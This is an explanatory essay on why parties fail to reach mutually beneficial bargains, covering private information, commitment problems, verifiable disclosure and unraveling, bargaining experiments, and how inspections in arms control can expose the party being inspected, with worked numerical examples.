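# Verification and commitment devices as remedies for bargaining failure, and how they can backfire

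## Why parties fail to reach deals that would benefit them all

A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement that was available. The term is used in game theory and the study of conflict, and it covers strikes that end on terms both sides could have signed on the first day, lawsuits whose fees use up the sum in dispute, and wars. The literature offers two main explanations. One party may have private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength, costs or values that the other does not, or the parties may be unable to commit to keeping their word.

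Each explanation suggests a remedy. Verification lets a party prove what it knows, through inspection or through evidence that nobody can fake. A commitment device makes a party carry out a stated action even when it would later prefer not to. Examples include contracts with penalties and, more recently, computer programs that act for their owners. Both remedies can do harm. Inspectors may discover weaknesses worth exploiting, and a party can use a commitment device to bind itself to threats as well as promises.

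### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon gave the problem its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He begins with the fact that both sides know before a war that fighting will bring losses. They could avoid those losses by agreeing at once to whatever division of the spoils they expect the war to produce. Many familiar explanations of war, such as the lack of a world government to prevent it or the attacker's expectation of gain, explain why a state might prefer war to the present state of affairs, but not why it would prefer war to every settlement its opponent would accept.

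In Fearon's example, two parties can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Alternatively, they can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each party between $31 and $69 leaves both better off. More generally, suppose a prize is worth 1, side A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer a peaceful division whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is the sum of the two costs, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

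The result assumes that the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle leave the range empty, but he thinks that side payments, taking turns or a lottery would usually allow a compromise. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, because the loser of a lottery must still honour the outcome.

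Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each party to the $100 dispute is sure that it will win, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. But two fully rational parties with the same information should estimate the same odds, a principle that Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. If such parties' estimates differ, one must know something the other does not. Sharing that information would reveal the range of deals that both prefer to war and save the cost of fighting, so a full explanation must also cover what stops them from sharing it.

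### Hidden strength and the motive to bluff

An example in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), adapted from earlier work by Slantchev and Tarar, shows what stops parties from reaching such deals. Two countries are close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and country 2 either accepts it or fights.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 2 knows which it is, while country 1 knows only that the two cases are equally likely. Game theorists call each possible version of a party's private information a type, so country 2 has two types. War is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the strong type and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the weak type, and each accepts any offer at least that good. Country 1 has three offers worth considering.

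| Share offered to country 2 | Weak type | Strong type | Country 1's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | accepts | accepts | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | accepts | fights | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 0 | fights | fights | 0.4 | 1 |

If country 1 offers 0.7, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.1, a weak opponent accepts and country 1 keeps 0.9, but a strong opponent fights, and the war is worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to country 1. The lower offer yields 0.5 on average, so country 1 chooses it. War follows half the time, and since each war wastes 0.2 in total, the average loss is 0.1, a tenth of the territory's value.

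Country 1 will risk a war even when it thinks country 2 is more likely strong than weak. If q is the chance that country 2 is strong, the low offer yields 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.9 − 0.8q, which exceeds 0.3 whenever q is below 0.75.

Neither country has made a mistake. Country 1's low offer and country 2's rule of fighting only when strong form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each type of each country does the best it can given the other's strategy and its beliefs about the other's type. Peaceful bargains existed whether country 2 was strong or weak. The bargaining range gives country 2 between 0.7 and 0.9 of the territory if it is strong, and between 0.1 and 0.3 if it is weak. Bargaining can still fail because these ranges do not overlap and country 1 cannot tell which type it faces.

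Country 1 learns nothing by asking country 2 how strong it is, because it knows that a weak country 2 would also claim to be strong. If country 1 believed the claim, the weak country's share would rise from 0.1 to 0.7. Fearon proves the point for a closely related model in which the other side's cost of fighting is hidden. When announcements cost nothing, and the state making the demand does not choose at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change. Costly signals convey more information, but only if a less resolute state would be unwilling to send them. Mobilising troops meets that condition largely because it makes war more likely.

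Fearon's historical cases fit the pattern, some better than others. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Hidden capability mattered more in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by boasting, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

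There is less evidence for hidden capability than for hidden resolve. Fearon concedes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent stood firm, although they often revised their view of the opponent's willingness to fight. He takes this as a hint that leaders may disagree about military odds more because a complicated world is hard to judge than because they keep secrets.

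The theory is also limited in what it can predict. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The comparison is almost literal in the two-country example, where Country 1 makes the same offer every time and whether war follows depends on a random draw it cannot see.

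### Why better haggling does not solve it

Replacing Country 1's single offer with a better bargaining procedure might still not guarantee a peaceful bargain. For ordinary trade, *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no voluntary procedure can secure every mutually beneficial deal without an outside subsidy when the buyer and seller each privately know what the good is worth to them and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both.

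In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to himself but has only a probability distribution for the other's value. To cover every possible bargaining procedure at once, Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can replace the game with a coordinator who takes a private report of each party's value and then carries out the strategy that party would have used. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new arrangement, because a party that gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore need to study only incentive-compatible arrangements, meaning those in which neither party gains by misreporting its value.

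The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. Under these assumptions, no incentive-compatible arrangement in which every type of buyer and seller expects at least to break even can produce trade in exactly those cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Roughly, the buyer must be rewarded for not understating their value and the seller for not overstating theirs, and the gains from trade are too small to fund both rewards.

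When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the required subsidy is 1/6, which equals the expected gain from trade. Without the subsidy, even under the best possible arrangement, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two thirds of hers plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.5 then asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55, so they miss a trade worth 0.2 to the pair.

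The loss is smaller than this may suggest, because the worthwhile trades that fail are the ones with the least to gain. Close to half of them fail, but the average gain under the best arrangement is still 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 available with full information. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that, for a much wider class of distributions, the loss is at most half of the full-information gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

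The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however rich he is. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) instead assumes that people will pay more for the object as they grow richer, and finds that fully efficient trade becomes possible if private information does not affect the traders' preferences too strongly. The paper also cites a series of proofs that trade approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Neither result is much help to two governments in a crisis.

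Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that values can fall anywhere in an interval, and they point out that with just two possible values on each side, a fixed price sometimes brings about every worthwhile trade. In the two-country example, bargaining fails even though there are only two types of country 2. Any arrangement that guarantees peace must give both types the same share, since otherwise the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other. The strong type will not take less than 0.7. Country 1 can secure 0.4 on average by fighting whichever type it meets, so it will not give up more than 0.6. No share satisfies both conditions, so no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

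Repeating the calculation with different odds separates two causes of war. If the chance of a strong opponent is at least two thirds, everyone would accept a flat share of 0.7. Between two thirds and 0.75, country 1 still risks war, but only because it makes the sole offer and can press for more, so a different bargaining procedure would keep the peace. Below two thirds, the private information itself is the obstacle to a peaceful deal.

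### Promises that will not hold

The second cause of failure does not require private information. In Fearon's account of preventive war, both sides know the current military odds and how they will shift. The declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a future attack.

Suppose the territory now yields 1 every year and both countries discount the future by a tenth a year, so the whole stream is worth 10. War costs each side 1, a tenth of the prize as before, and the winner keeps the territory for good. The rising country would win with probability 0.2 this year and 0.8 in every later year. If the declining country fights this year, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

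The most the rising country can offer this year is the whole of the year's yield, which is worth 1. From next year it will have the upper hand and will concede only enough to keep its rival from fighting, which is 0.1 a year, or 0.9 in today's terms. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the declining country, which attacks because it expects 7 from war. Both countries would do better with a permanent division of each year's yield, 0.75 to the declining country and 0.25 to the rising one. The declining country would get 7.5 in total, and the rising country would get 2.5 rather than the 1 it expects from war. The rising country would gladly promise those terms today, but both countries know that it would have an incentive to break the promise next year.

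In Fearon's general formula, the declining side B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor and p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of victory now and later. With the numbers above, a rise from 0.2 to 0.24 would be enough to prompt an attack. The threshold is this low partly because the model assumes that the rising side makes all the demands and leaves its rival no more than the value of fighting. A country that expected to keep some bargaining power would tolerate a larger shift.

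First-strike advantages create a similar problem. If attacking first rather than second raises a country's chance of winning by more than both sides' costs of war combined, no division of the prize leaves both sides content to wait. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. He is nearly as cautious about preventive motives in 1914. Germany feared Russia's growing power and could not have trusted a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans, but in his reading this fear mainly made Germany more willing to take a risk it might otherwise have avoided.

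### Demands that do not fit together

Fearon stops at these two mechanisms. He considers coordination failures only briefly, and finds it far-fetched that two states that wanted the same peaceful outcome would fail to reach it by talking. Coordination is harder when both parties want peace but prefer different peaceful outcomes. Clifton adds this as a third cause in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on how highly capable AI systems might come to fight one another.

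Suppose that, in the example of the two countries, everyone knows that country 2 is strong. Both countries would then prefer any share for country 2 between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. But country 1 publicly binds itself to give no more than 0.75 before it learns that country 2 has bound itself to accept no less than 0.85. They fight, even though neither is hiding its strength and both commitments are perfectly binding. Each country may have chosen sensibly if it thought the other was likely enough to have settled for less. Making commitments more credible does not remove this risk, as Clifton notes, because a party must sometimes commit itself while still uncertain what the other has committed to.

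### What each remedy would have to change

In the two-country example, verification works only if country 1 sees proof of country 2's type before making its offer. Country 1 would then offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and 0.1 to a weak one, both would accept, and the average waste of 0.1 would disappear. But country 1 would receive the whole saving, raising its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. A strong country 2 gets 0.7 with or without the inspection, so even the slightest burden or danger from being open gives it enough reason to refuse.

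A commitment device can give the strong type a reason to prove its strength. If country 1 binds itself in advance to offer 0.75 to an opponent that provides proof, the strong type gains 0.05 by doing so, and country 1 still averages 0.575, more than it gets from the gamble. The promise has to be binding because, once country 1 has seen the proof, it would rather cut the offer to 0.7. In the case of the rising power, the device would have to hold that country to its 0.25 a year even after it had become able to take more.

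The effect of a commitment device depends heavily on which action it binds. Suppose country 2, whatever its type, could bind itself to refuse anything below 0.7. A settlement would then leave country 1 at most 0.3, less than the 0.4 it can expect from fighting, so the chance of war would rise from one half to certainty.

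## Proving private information with evidence

A weak country can claim to be strong without giving anything up, and it can mobilise troops if the bluff is worth the resources, but it cannot show an inspector tanks that it does not own. Game theorists call the claim cheap talk and the mobilisation a costly signal. Showing the tanks would be verifiable disclosure, which means presenting evidence that nobody can fake.

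A party can still withhold such evidence, or show only part of it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) sets out the usual model, in which the informed party (the sender) makes a statement about its type that must be true but can be as vague as the sender likes. For example, the owner of a machine worth $4,000 can prove that it is worth exactly that, prove only that it is worth at least $3,000, or show nothing. The owner cannot prove that it is worth $5,000. The other party (the receiver) sees the evidence and then responds, for example with a price or an offer.

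### Why silence counts as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a receiver may learn everything the sender knows even though nobody forces the sender to disclose it. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. The seller knows its value and has a surveyor's certificate that proves it. Several buyers compete for the machine, so its price equals the value they expect it to have.

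| Sellers still silent | Price without a certificate | Silent sellers who would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All five types | $3,000 | $4,000 and $5,000 |
| $1,000 to $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 only | $1,000 | None |

If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average of $3,000, and the owners of the two best machines would do better by showing their certificates. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller's machine is worth at most $3,000 and lower their price to the new average of $2,000. The next seller then has a reason to disclose, and the process repeats until only the owner of the worst machine has nothing to gain from disclosing. Buyers can then infer the value of a silent seller's machine as well as if they had seen its certificate. This chain of inferences is called unraveling.

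Ali and colleagues separate the argument into two parts. First, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists because buyers can assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, which makes silence unprofitable. Second, no equilibrium exists in which some sellers hide information, because in any group of sellers whom buyers cannot tell apart, the owner of the best machine would get a higher price by revealing its quality.

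When unraveling works, the availability of proof is enough to remove the harm that private information does in bargaining, and disclosure need not be compulsory. Unraveling depends on several conditions. The evidence must exist, the receiver must know that the sender has it, and showing it must cost nothing. Each type must gain by distinguishing itself from the types below it. The receiver must also draw the right conclusion from silence and be able to adjust its response to what it learns.

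### Missing evidence, costly evidence and blunt responses

Dye (1985) studied what happens when the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose that only half of the sellers have a certificate, whatever their machine is worth, and that buyers cannot tell which half. A silent seller may be hiding a poor result or may have no certificate, so buyers will pay about $2,570 when no certificate is shown. Sellers whose certificates show a value of $1,000 or $2,000 stay silent and get this higher price, while those with better certificates disclose them. Owners of good machines who have no certificate lose out, since a $5,000 machine then sells for little more than half its value.

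Hiding bad results becomes harder as evidence becomes more common. If nine in ten sellers have a certificate, the price of an uncertified machine drops to about $1,710, and only the owners of the worst machines gain by concealing what they know. Routine inspections could therefore help even where nobody has to publish the results, because buyers would have less reason to believe that a seller who shows no certificate doesn't have one.

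Doubts about evidence can delay agreement when bargaining goes on over time. *Bargaining with hard evidence* analyses parties who may be unable to identify the value of a good, and who can conceal proof of it. The delay and the resulting loss shrink as the parties become better at identifying the value, and grow as they become more impatient. If the time horizon is very long, the parties agree immediately, provided that they are at least slightly impatient and interact often enough. Perfectly patient parties trade only if someone discloses evidence.

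Disclosure costs, which Jovanovic (1982) analysed, can also stop the chain partway. If a certificate costs $1,200, the owner of a $5,000 machine nets $3,800 by disclosing, which is more than the $3,000 buyers would pay if every seller stayed silent. Once that owner discloses, the price of an uncertified machine falls to $2,500, so the owner of the $4,000 machine also discloses and nets $2,800. The uncertified price then falls to $2,000. The next seller would net only $1,800 by disclosing and so stays silent, which leaves buyers unable to distinguish the three worst machines. The fees are also wasted in this market, because every machine would have sold anyway and the certificates only change the prices, but the same fee could be well worth paying in a dispute that would otherwise end in war.

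Unraveling can fail even with free evidence if the receiver has only a few possible responses. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a seller whose product has a quality between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely. In one version, the seller makes money only if the buyer takes the product together with an add-on, which she does only if she expects the product's quality to be at least 0.75. The seller only needs to prove that the quality is above 0.5, because the average quality above that line is exactly 0.75. A seller with a quality of 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, since the buyer already takes the bundle. If he proves no more than that, she can't distinguish him from a seller with a quality of 0.55, whose bundle she would refuse if she knew its quality. She buys the bundle half the time, compared with a quarter of the time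 under full disclosure.

The same market also has an equilibrium with full disclosure, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium the parties will reach. The problem matters less for a government that can propose any division of a territory than for one that can only accept or reject a finished treaty.

### Who keeps the gain from disclosure

Competition between buyers ensures that the owner of a good machine is paid for proving its quality. A party facing a single opponent who can make a final offer has no such protection. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. If she does, the monopolist charges her exactly that amount, and she is no better off than if she had bought nothing. Likewise, a customer who proves her exact risk to a monopoly insurer gets a contract she is only just willing to accept.

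The strong country in the two-country example is in the same position. Free proof of its strength can prevent war, but the country then gets an offer of only 0.7, which is what it would get by fighting. Because it gains nothing by disclosing, there is also an equilibrium in which it stays silent, country 1 always offers 0.1, and war follows half the time.

Even a very small cost of proof removes the peaceful equilibrium. If proof costs the strong country 0.01, it would rather fight, even though a deal would save the two countries 0.2 together. Country 1 would be willing to pay this cost, but its promise to do so would have to be binding.

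If country 2 made the final offer instead, a strong country 2 that had proved its strength could demand 0.9, because country 1 would expect only 0.1 from war. It would therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to prove its strength. If the two countries split the saving from avoiding war evenly, it would receive 0.8 and be willing to give up at most 0.1. Two negotiators with identical secrets can therefore differ on whether the same inspection is worth accepting, depending on how much of the saving each expects to keep.

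Vague evidence can divide the gain more evenly without changing who makes the offer. In a version of the example where country 2 can have any strength between the weak and strong levels, war is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.1 to 0.7 to it. Without disclosure, country 1 does best by offering 0.3, and two thirds of its possible opponents fight. If country 2 proves only which of three bands its war value falls into (0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.5 to 0.7), country 1 does best by offering the top of the band, because with a lower offer it would lose more through the risk of war than it would save in territory.

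War disappears, and country 2 now receives 0.1 more than its war value on average, which is half of what peace saves. Country 1's average payoff also rises, from 0.43 to 0.5. Country 1 would get 0.6 if country 2 proved its exact strength, but country 2 has no reason to do that because country 1 would then offer it only its war value. Country 2 also gains nothing by revealing less, as long as country 1 takes any unexpected vagueness as a sign of weakness.

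This solution is weak because it relies on both countries expecting the same bands and interpreting departures from them in the same way. *From Design to Disclosure* studies a broad class of games in which full disclosure never strictly benefits the sender. Its main theorem shows that any pair of average payoffs a sender could produce by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information can also arise, at least approximately, in an equilibrium where disclosure is voluntary. The possible outcomes therefore range from full disclosure to complete silence.

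Ali and colleagues apply the result to genetic tests in insurance. If customers are allowed to show their results to an insurer, they could do almost as well as if information were released in the way that suits them best. They could also be worse off than if they could not disclose their results. In 2008 the United States Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. In this model, whether such a ban helps customers depends on which equilibrium would have prevailed without it.

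A party may also keep quiet for reasons other than having nothing to gain. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015) for cases in which disclosure fails even though it is free and the receiver is certain the evidence exists. In their own full version of the war example, inspectors who measure country 2's strength also discover its vulnerabilities, so disclosure leaves it worse off.

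### Strength can be shown more easily than resolve

An inspector can count missiles but cannot observe how much loss a government would accept before giving up a territory. This limits what disclosure can do, since Fearon's historical cases better support mistakes about resolve than mistakes about military strength as an explanation for war. Outsiders can examine some things that affect resolve, such as food stocks, air-raid shelters and public finances, which help determine how much a war would hurt. But the value leaders place on the disputed territory is a fact about their intentions, which may change. Cabinet minutes full of firm language are weak evidence of those intentions, because an irresolute government would be as willing to produce them as a resolute one.

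A country that proves its strength may still face war if its opponent doubts its resolve. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that country 2 is strong and would win with probability 0.8. Country 1 still does not know whether war would cost country 2 0.1, as before, or 0.5 because its public has little appetite for fighting. War is worth 0.7 to country 2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. If the cases are equally likely, an offer of 0.7 keeps the peace and leaves country 1 with 0.3. An offer of 0.3 leaves country 1 with 0.7 if country 2 is irresolute and accepts, but leads to a war worth 0.1 to country 1 if country 2 is resolute, for an average of 0.4. Country 1 therefore makes the lower offer, and war breaks out half the time even though the inspection succeeded.

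Parties without evidence may have to rely on costly signals. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019) describes the standard theory of labour disputes, in which a side can credibly show that an offer is too low only by being willing to endure a strike. That side then proves its point by suffering part of the loss that an early agreement would have avoided.

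### How people treat silence in experiments

Unraveling also requires receivers to be suspicious of silence, and many people are not suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver, who then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they said they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were too trusting when they had no repeated feedback.

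The senders in this experiment were mostly responding sensibly to receivers who did not apply the theory's logic. If buyers in the machine market pay $2,500 for a machine without a certificate, the owners of the two worst machines are right to keep quiet, and buyers overpay them by $1,000 on average. Experienced negotiators may do better, since a union and an employer that bargain every year get more feedback than strangers in a laboratory.

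### Strikes over a pie of unknown size

Experiments on hidden information in bargaining usually ask two people to divide a sum of money, called the pie, when only one of them knows how large it is. If they cannot agree, both get nothing, which the literature calls a strike. *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, 1991) used this design with two possible pie sizes. The players could communicate freely, but the informed player's claims about the pie were cheap talk, since the other player could not verify them.

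To see when strikes should occur, suppose a pie is equally likely to be $2 or $6. The informed player would always like to say that it is $2. If the players never strike, the uninformed player must therefore receive the same amount whatever the pie's size, and that amount can be at most $2. By holding out for a large share of the $6 and accepting a strike whenever the pie is small, the uninformed player can expect up to $3 on average, which no arrangement without strikes can match. Forsythe and colleagues call such strikes incentive-efficient. If the larger pie were only $3, holding out would yield at most $1.50 on average, less than a guaranteed $2, and strikes would serve no purpose.

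Forsythe and colleagues compared treatments in which strikes could be incentive-efficient with treatments in which efficiency ruled strikes out, and found this distinction very helpful in explaining when strikes happened. Their subjects also varied considerably in altruism and attitude to risk, so the experimenters could not fully control what the players knew about one another, even though they had set the monetary stakes. The main conclusions seemed to survive this problem. Proving resolve is difficult for a similar reason, because people's preferences remain hidden even when the prize is known.

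Camerer and colleagues extended the design to six pie sizes and gave each pair just ten seconds to reach a deal. The players bargained only through offers and counteroffers that both could see. The theory makes a prediction for this game that does not depend on how people haggle. Let γ be the probability of a deal and π the size of the pie, with subscripts L and S for a larger and a smaller pie. An informed player with the larger pie must not gain by acting as if it were smaller, and a player with the smaller pie must not gain by acting as if it were larger. Adding the two conditions together gives

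(γ_L − γ_S)(π_L − π_S) ≥ 0,

so deals must be at least as frequent when the pie is larger. Otherwise an informed player with a large pie could pretend that it was small, pay less and face no greater risk of a strike.

The experiment confirmed that strikes became less common as the pie grew. When the pie was small, the players who agreed tended to split it equally. When it was large, most payoffs were close to one of two theoretical predictions, one favouring equality and the other efficiency. A machine-learning model could predict which pairs would fail to agree about as accurately from the pattern of early offers as from the size of the pie. A mediator might therefore spot a likely breakdown without knowing what the informed player knew.

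People sometimes overcome private information better than theory predicts. In the earlier experiments that Camerer and colleagues review, pairs in which each side had private information disagreed less often than predicted when they could talk face to face or exchange messages freely. When the players could make only a single offer, disagreements were more common and the theory's main predictions held up well. Cheap talk may help ordinary bargainers more than the fully strategic ones in the models, but these results are only limited reassurance about adversaries who expect each other to bluff.

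### Adding evidence to the negotiation

In a pie-splitting game, the player with a small pie would benefit from proof, because they cannot otherwise convince the other side that there is little to share. They are in the same position as the strong country in the war example. *Bargaining with Voluntary Disclosure and Endogenous Matching* reports a recent experiment with a similar prediction. If informed players can disclose after being paired, those with low types should disclose more often, to avoid disagreement. If they can disclose before the pairs form, those with high types may disclose more, because the information helps them get a better partner. The results supported many of the theory's predictions. Whether a high or low type is good news therefore depends on whether the sender is trying to attract a partner or get better terms from one.

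Timing also matters in final-offer arbitration, where each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one. Pecorino, Solomon and van Boening (2020), in *Bargaining with Voluntary Transmission of Private Information*, tested whether people with a strong case would reveal it. If they reveal it before the proposals go in, the other side can use the information to write a better proposal. Participants with a strong case disclosed in 40% of negotiations when disclosure came before the proposals and in 60% when it came after. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, but many people disclosed early despite having a reason not to, and many kept quiet even when disclosure could no longer help their opponent's proposal.

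Disclosure was also incomplete in an earlier experiment on pretrial bargaining by two of the same researchers, Pecorino and Van Boening (2019). Plaintiffs could pay to reveal how strong their case was. In theory, all plaintiffs with strong cases should have done so and all those with weak cases should have stayed silent, but only 67% of those with strong cases disclosed and 75% of those with weak cases stayed silent. If the two kinds of case were equally common, about three in ten silent plaintiffs would have had a strong one. A defendant who assumed that every silent plaintiff had a weak case would have offered too little to those with strong cases and risked a trial.

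More information can also make agreement less likely. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) studied laboratory negotiations over several issues at once. Giving the parties more information raised the rate of agreement when the surplus to be shared was small. When the surplus was large, more information could lower the rate, because better-informed bargainers took greater risks.

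## How inspection can expose the party inspected

So far, the inspectors in the two-country example have reported only whether country 2 is strong or weak. Real inspectors walk through bases, read records and question staff, so they may also learn things they weren't sent to find. In the full version of their war example, DiGiovanni and Clifton give country 2 such a secret, a weak point that country 1 could attack if it knew where it was.

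### A weak point at one of two sites

The weak point is at one of two sites, which country 1 considers equally likely. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on either site, whether or not the two countries also go to war over the territory. Suppose that if it hits the right site, country 1 gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.15, while if it hits the wrong site, country 1 loses 0.10. Without better information about the location, the expected value of an attack to country 1 is 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.025, so it attacks neither site. It would attack only if it were more than two thirds sure of the location.

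Inspectors measuring country 2's strength also discover which site is vulnerable, and country 1 can then attack it for a guaranteed gain of 0.05. A strong country 2 that admits inspectors gets country 1's offer of 0.7 but loses 0.15 in the attack, leaving it with 0.55. It would get 0.7 by refusing inspection and fighting over the territory, so it refuses. A weak country 2 also refuses, because it too would lose 0.15 by admitting inspectors. Since both types refuse, country 1 learns nothing from the refusal. It goes back to offering 0.1, and war again breaks out half the time.

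Unraveling cannot help here, because even if country 1 took every refusal as a sign of weakness, a strong country 2 would at worst face a war worth 0.7, which is still better than being inspected.

The binding promise of 0.75 for proof of strength, which worked before, is also too small, because the attack would leave the strong country with only 0.60. Country 1 would have to promise at least 0.85. It would still prefer this to war with a strong opponent, because it would keep 0.15 of the territory and gain 0.05 from the attack, twice what it gets from such a war. Both countries could do better if country 1 bound itself not to attack, since country 2 loses 0.10 more from the attack than country 1 gains. But country 1 prefers to attack once the inspectors have reported, so an ordinary promise of restraint isn't credible. DiGiovanni and Clifton's own solution lets country 2 disclose only to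 an opponent whose commitments rule out such an attack.

### Enough openness to deter cheating, but not too much

The same difficulty may explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world production. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that this waste is as puzzling as war, because rivals could often agree on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the money. They find fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation. A government cannot show an inspector its resolve, but it can open its factories to show that it isn't building missiles. A full explanation must also account for why governments keep their factories closed.

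In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period A offers terms on the issues in dispute, and B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the terms, and whether to invest secretly in arms. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ, after which B can demand permanently better terms. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is low when A has only its own spies and satellites and higher when B allows monitoring. A can respond to arming with war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up, all of which are costly.

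Under an arms control deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it detects no arming. A deal without inspections can last if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where δ is the discount factor. S is the surplus, meaning the total value that the two states would lose if the deal collapsed. G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat: the gain from arming, multiplied by the chance of success and discounted by one period, minus the cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward that A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the weapons appear or because it catches a failed attempt. A cannot offer more than S, because it would then prefer to let the deal collapse.

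Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, arming succeeds with probability 0.2 and costs 0.05, the surplus is 0.5 and the gain from arming is 1.5. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.05 = 0.22. The expected penalty is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 0.5, or 0.09 + 0.36τ, where τ is the probability that A detects a failed attempt. This probability must therefore be at least 0.36, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It rises steeply if B can arm faster, reaching about 0.70 when the success rate is 0.3. It falls to about 0.11 if the gain from arming is 1 instead of 1.5. This is why a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons, where cheating would matter less, needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

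If A's own intelligence is inadequate, B can supplement it by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection reveals nothing else of military use, some level of openness always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The proof assumes that A can react quickly, so arming has little chance of succeeding in any one period. In the numerical example, a success rate of 0.4 per period would make cheating worthwhile even if A were certain to detect it.

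The security requirement arises because inspectors usually learn other useful things. B must not become so exposed that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. Suppose the whole stream of benefits is worth 10. Conflict now would give A 8.5 and B 1, wasting the surplus of 0.5. Once B had armed, conflict would be worth 2.5 to it. If B expelled the inspectors and tried to arm, it could expect 0.9 × (0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1) − 0.05 = 1.12. To prevent this, the deal must give B about 1.24 from the next period on, which leaves A with at most 8.76. If inspection raises the value of conflict to A above 8.76, no division of the benefits will satisfy both states.

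Suppose A can detect only a tenth of failed attempts without B's help. The table shows what happens when each additional tenth that A can detect also shifts some of the value of conflict from B to A.

| Shift to A for each 0.1 of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe for B | Can they make a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.61 | Yes |
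| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.36 | No |

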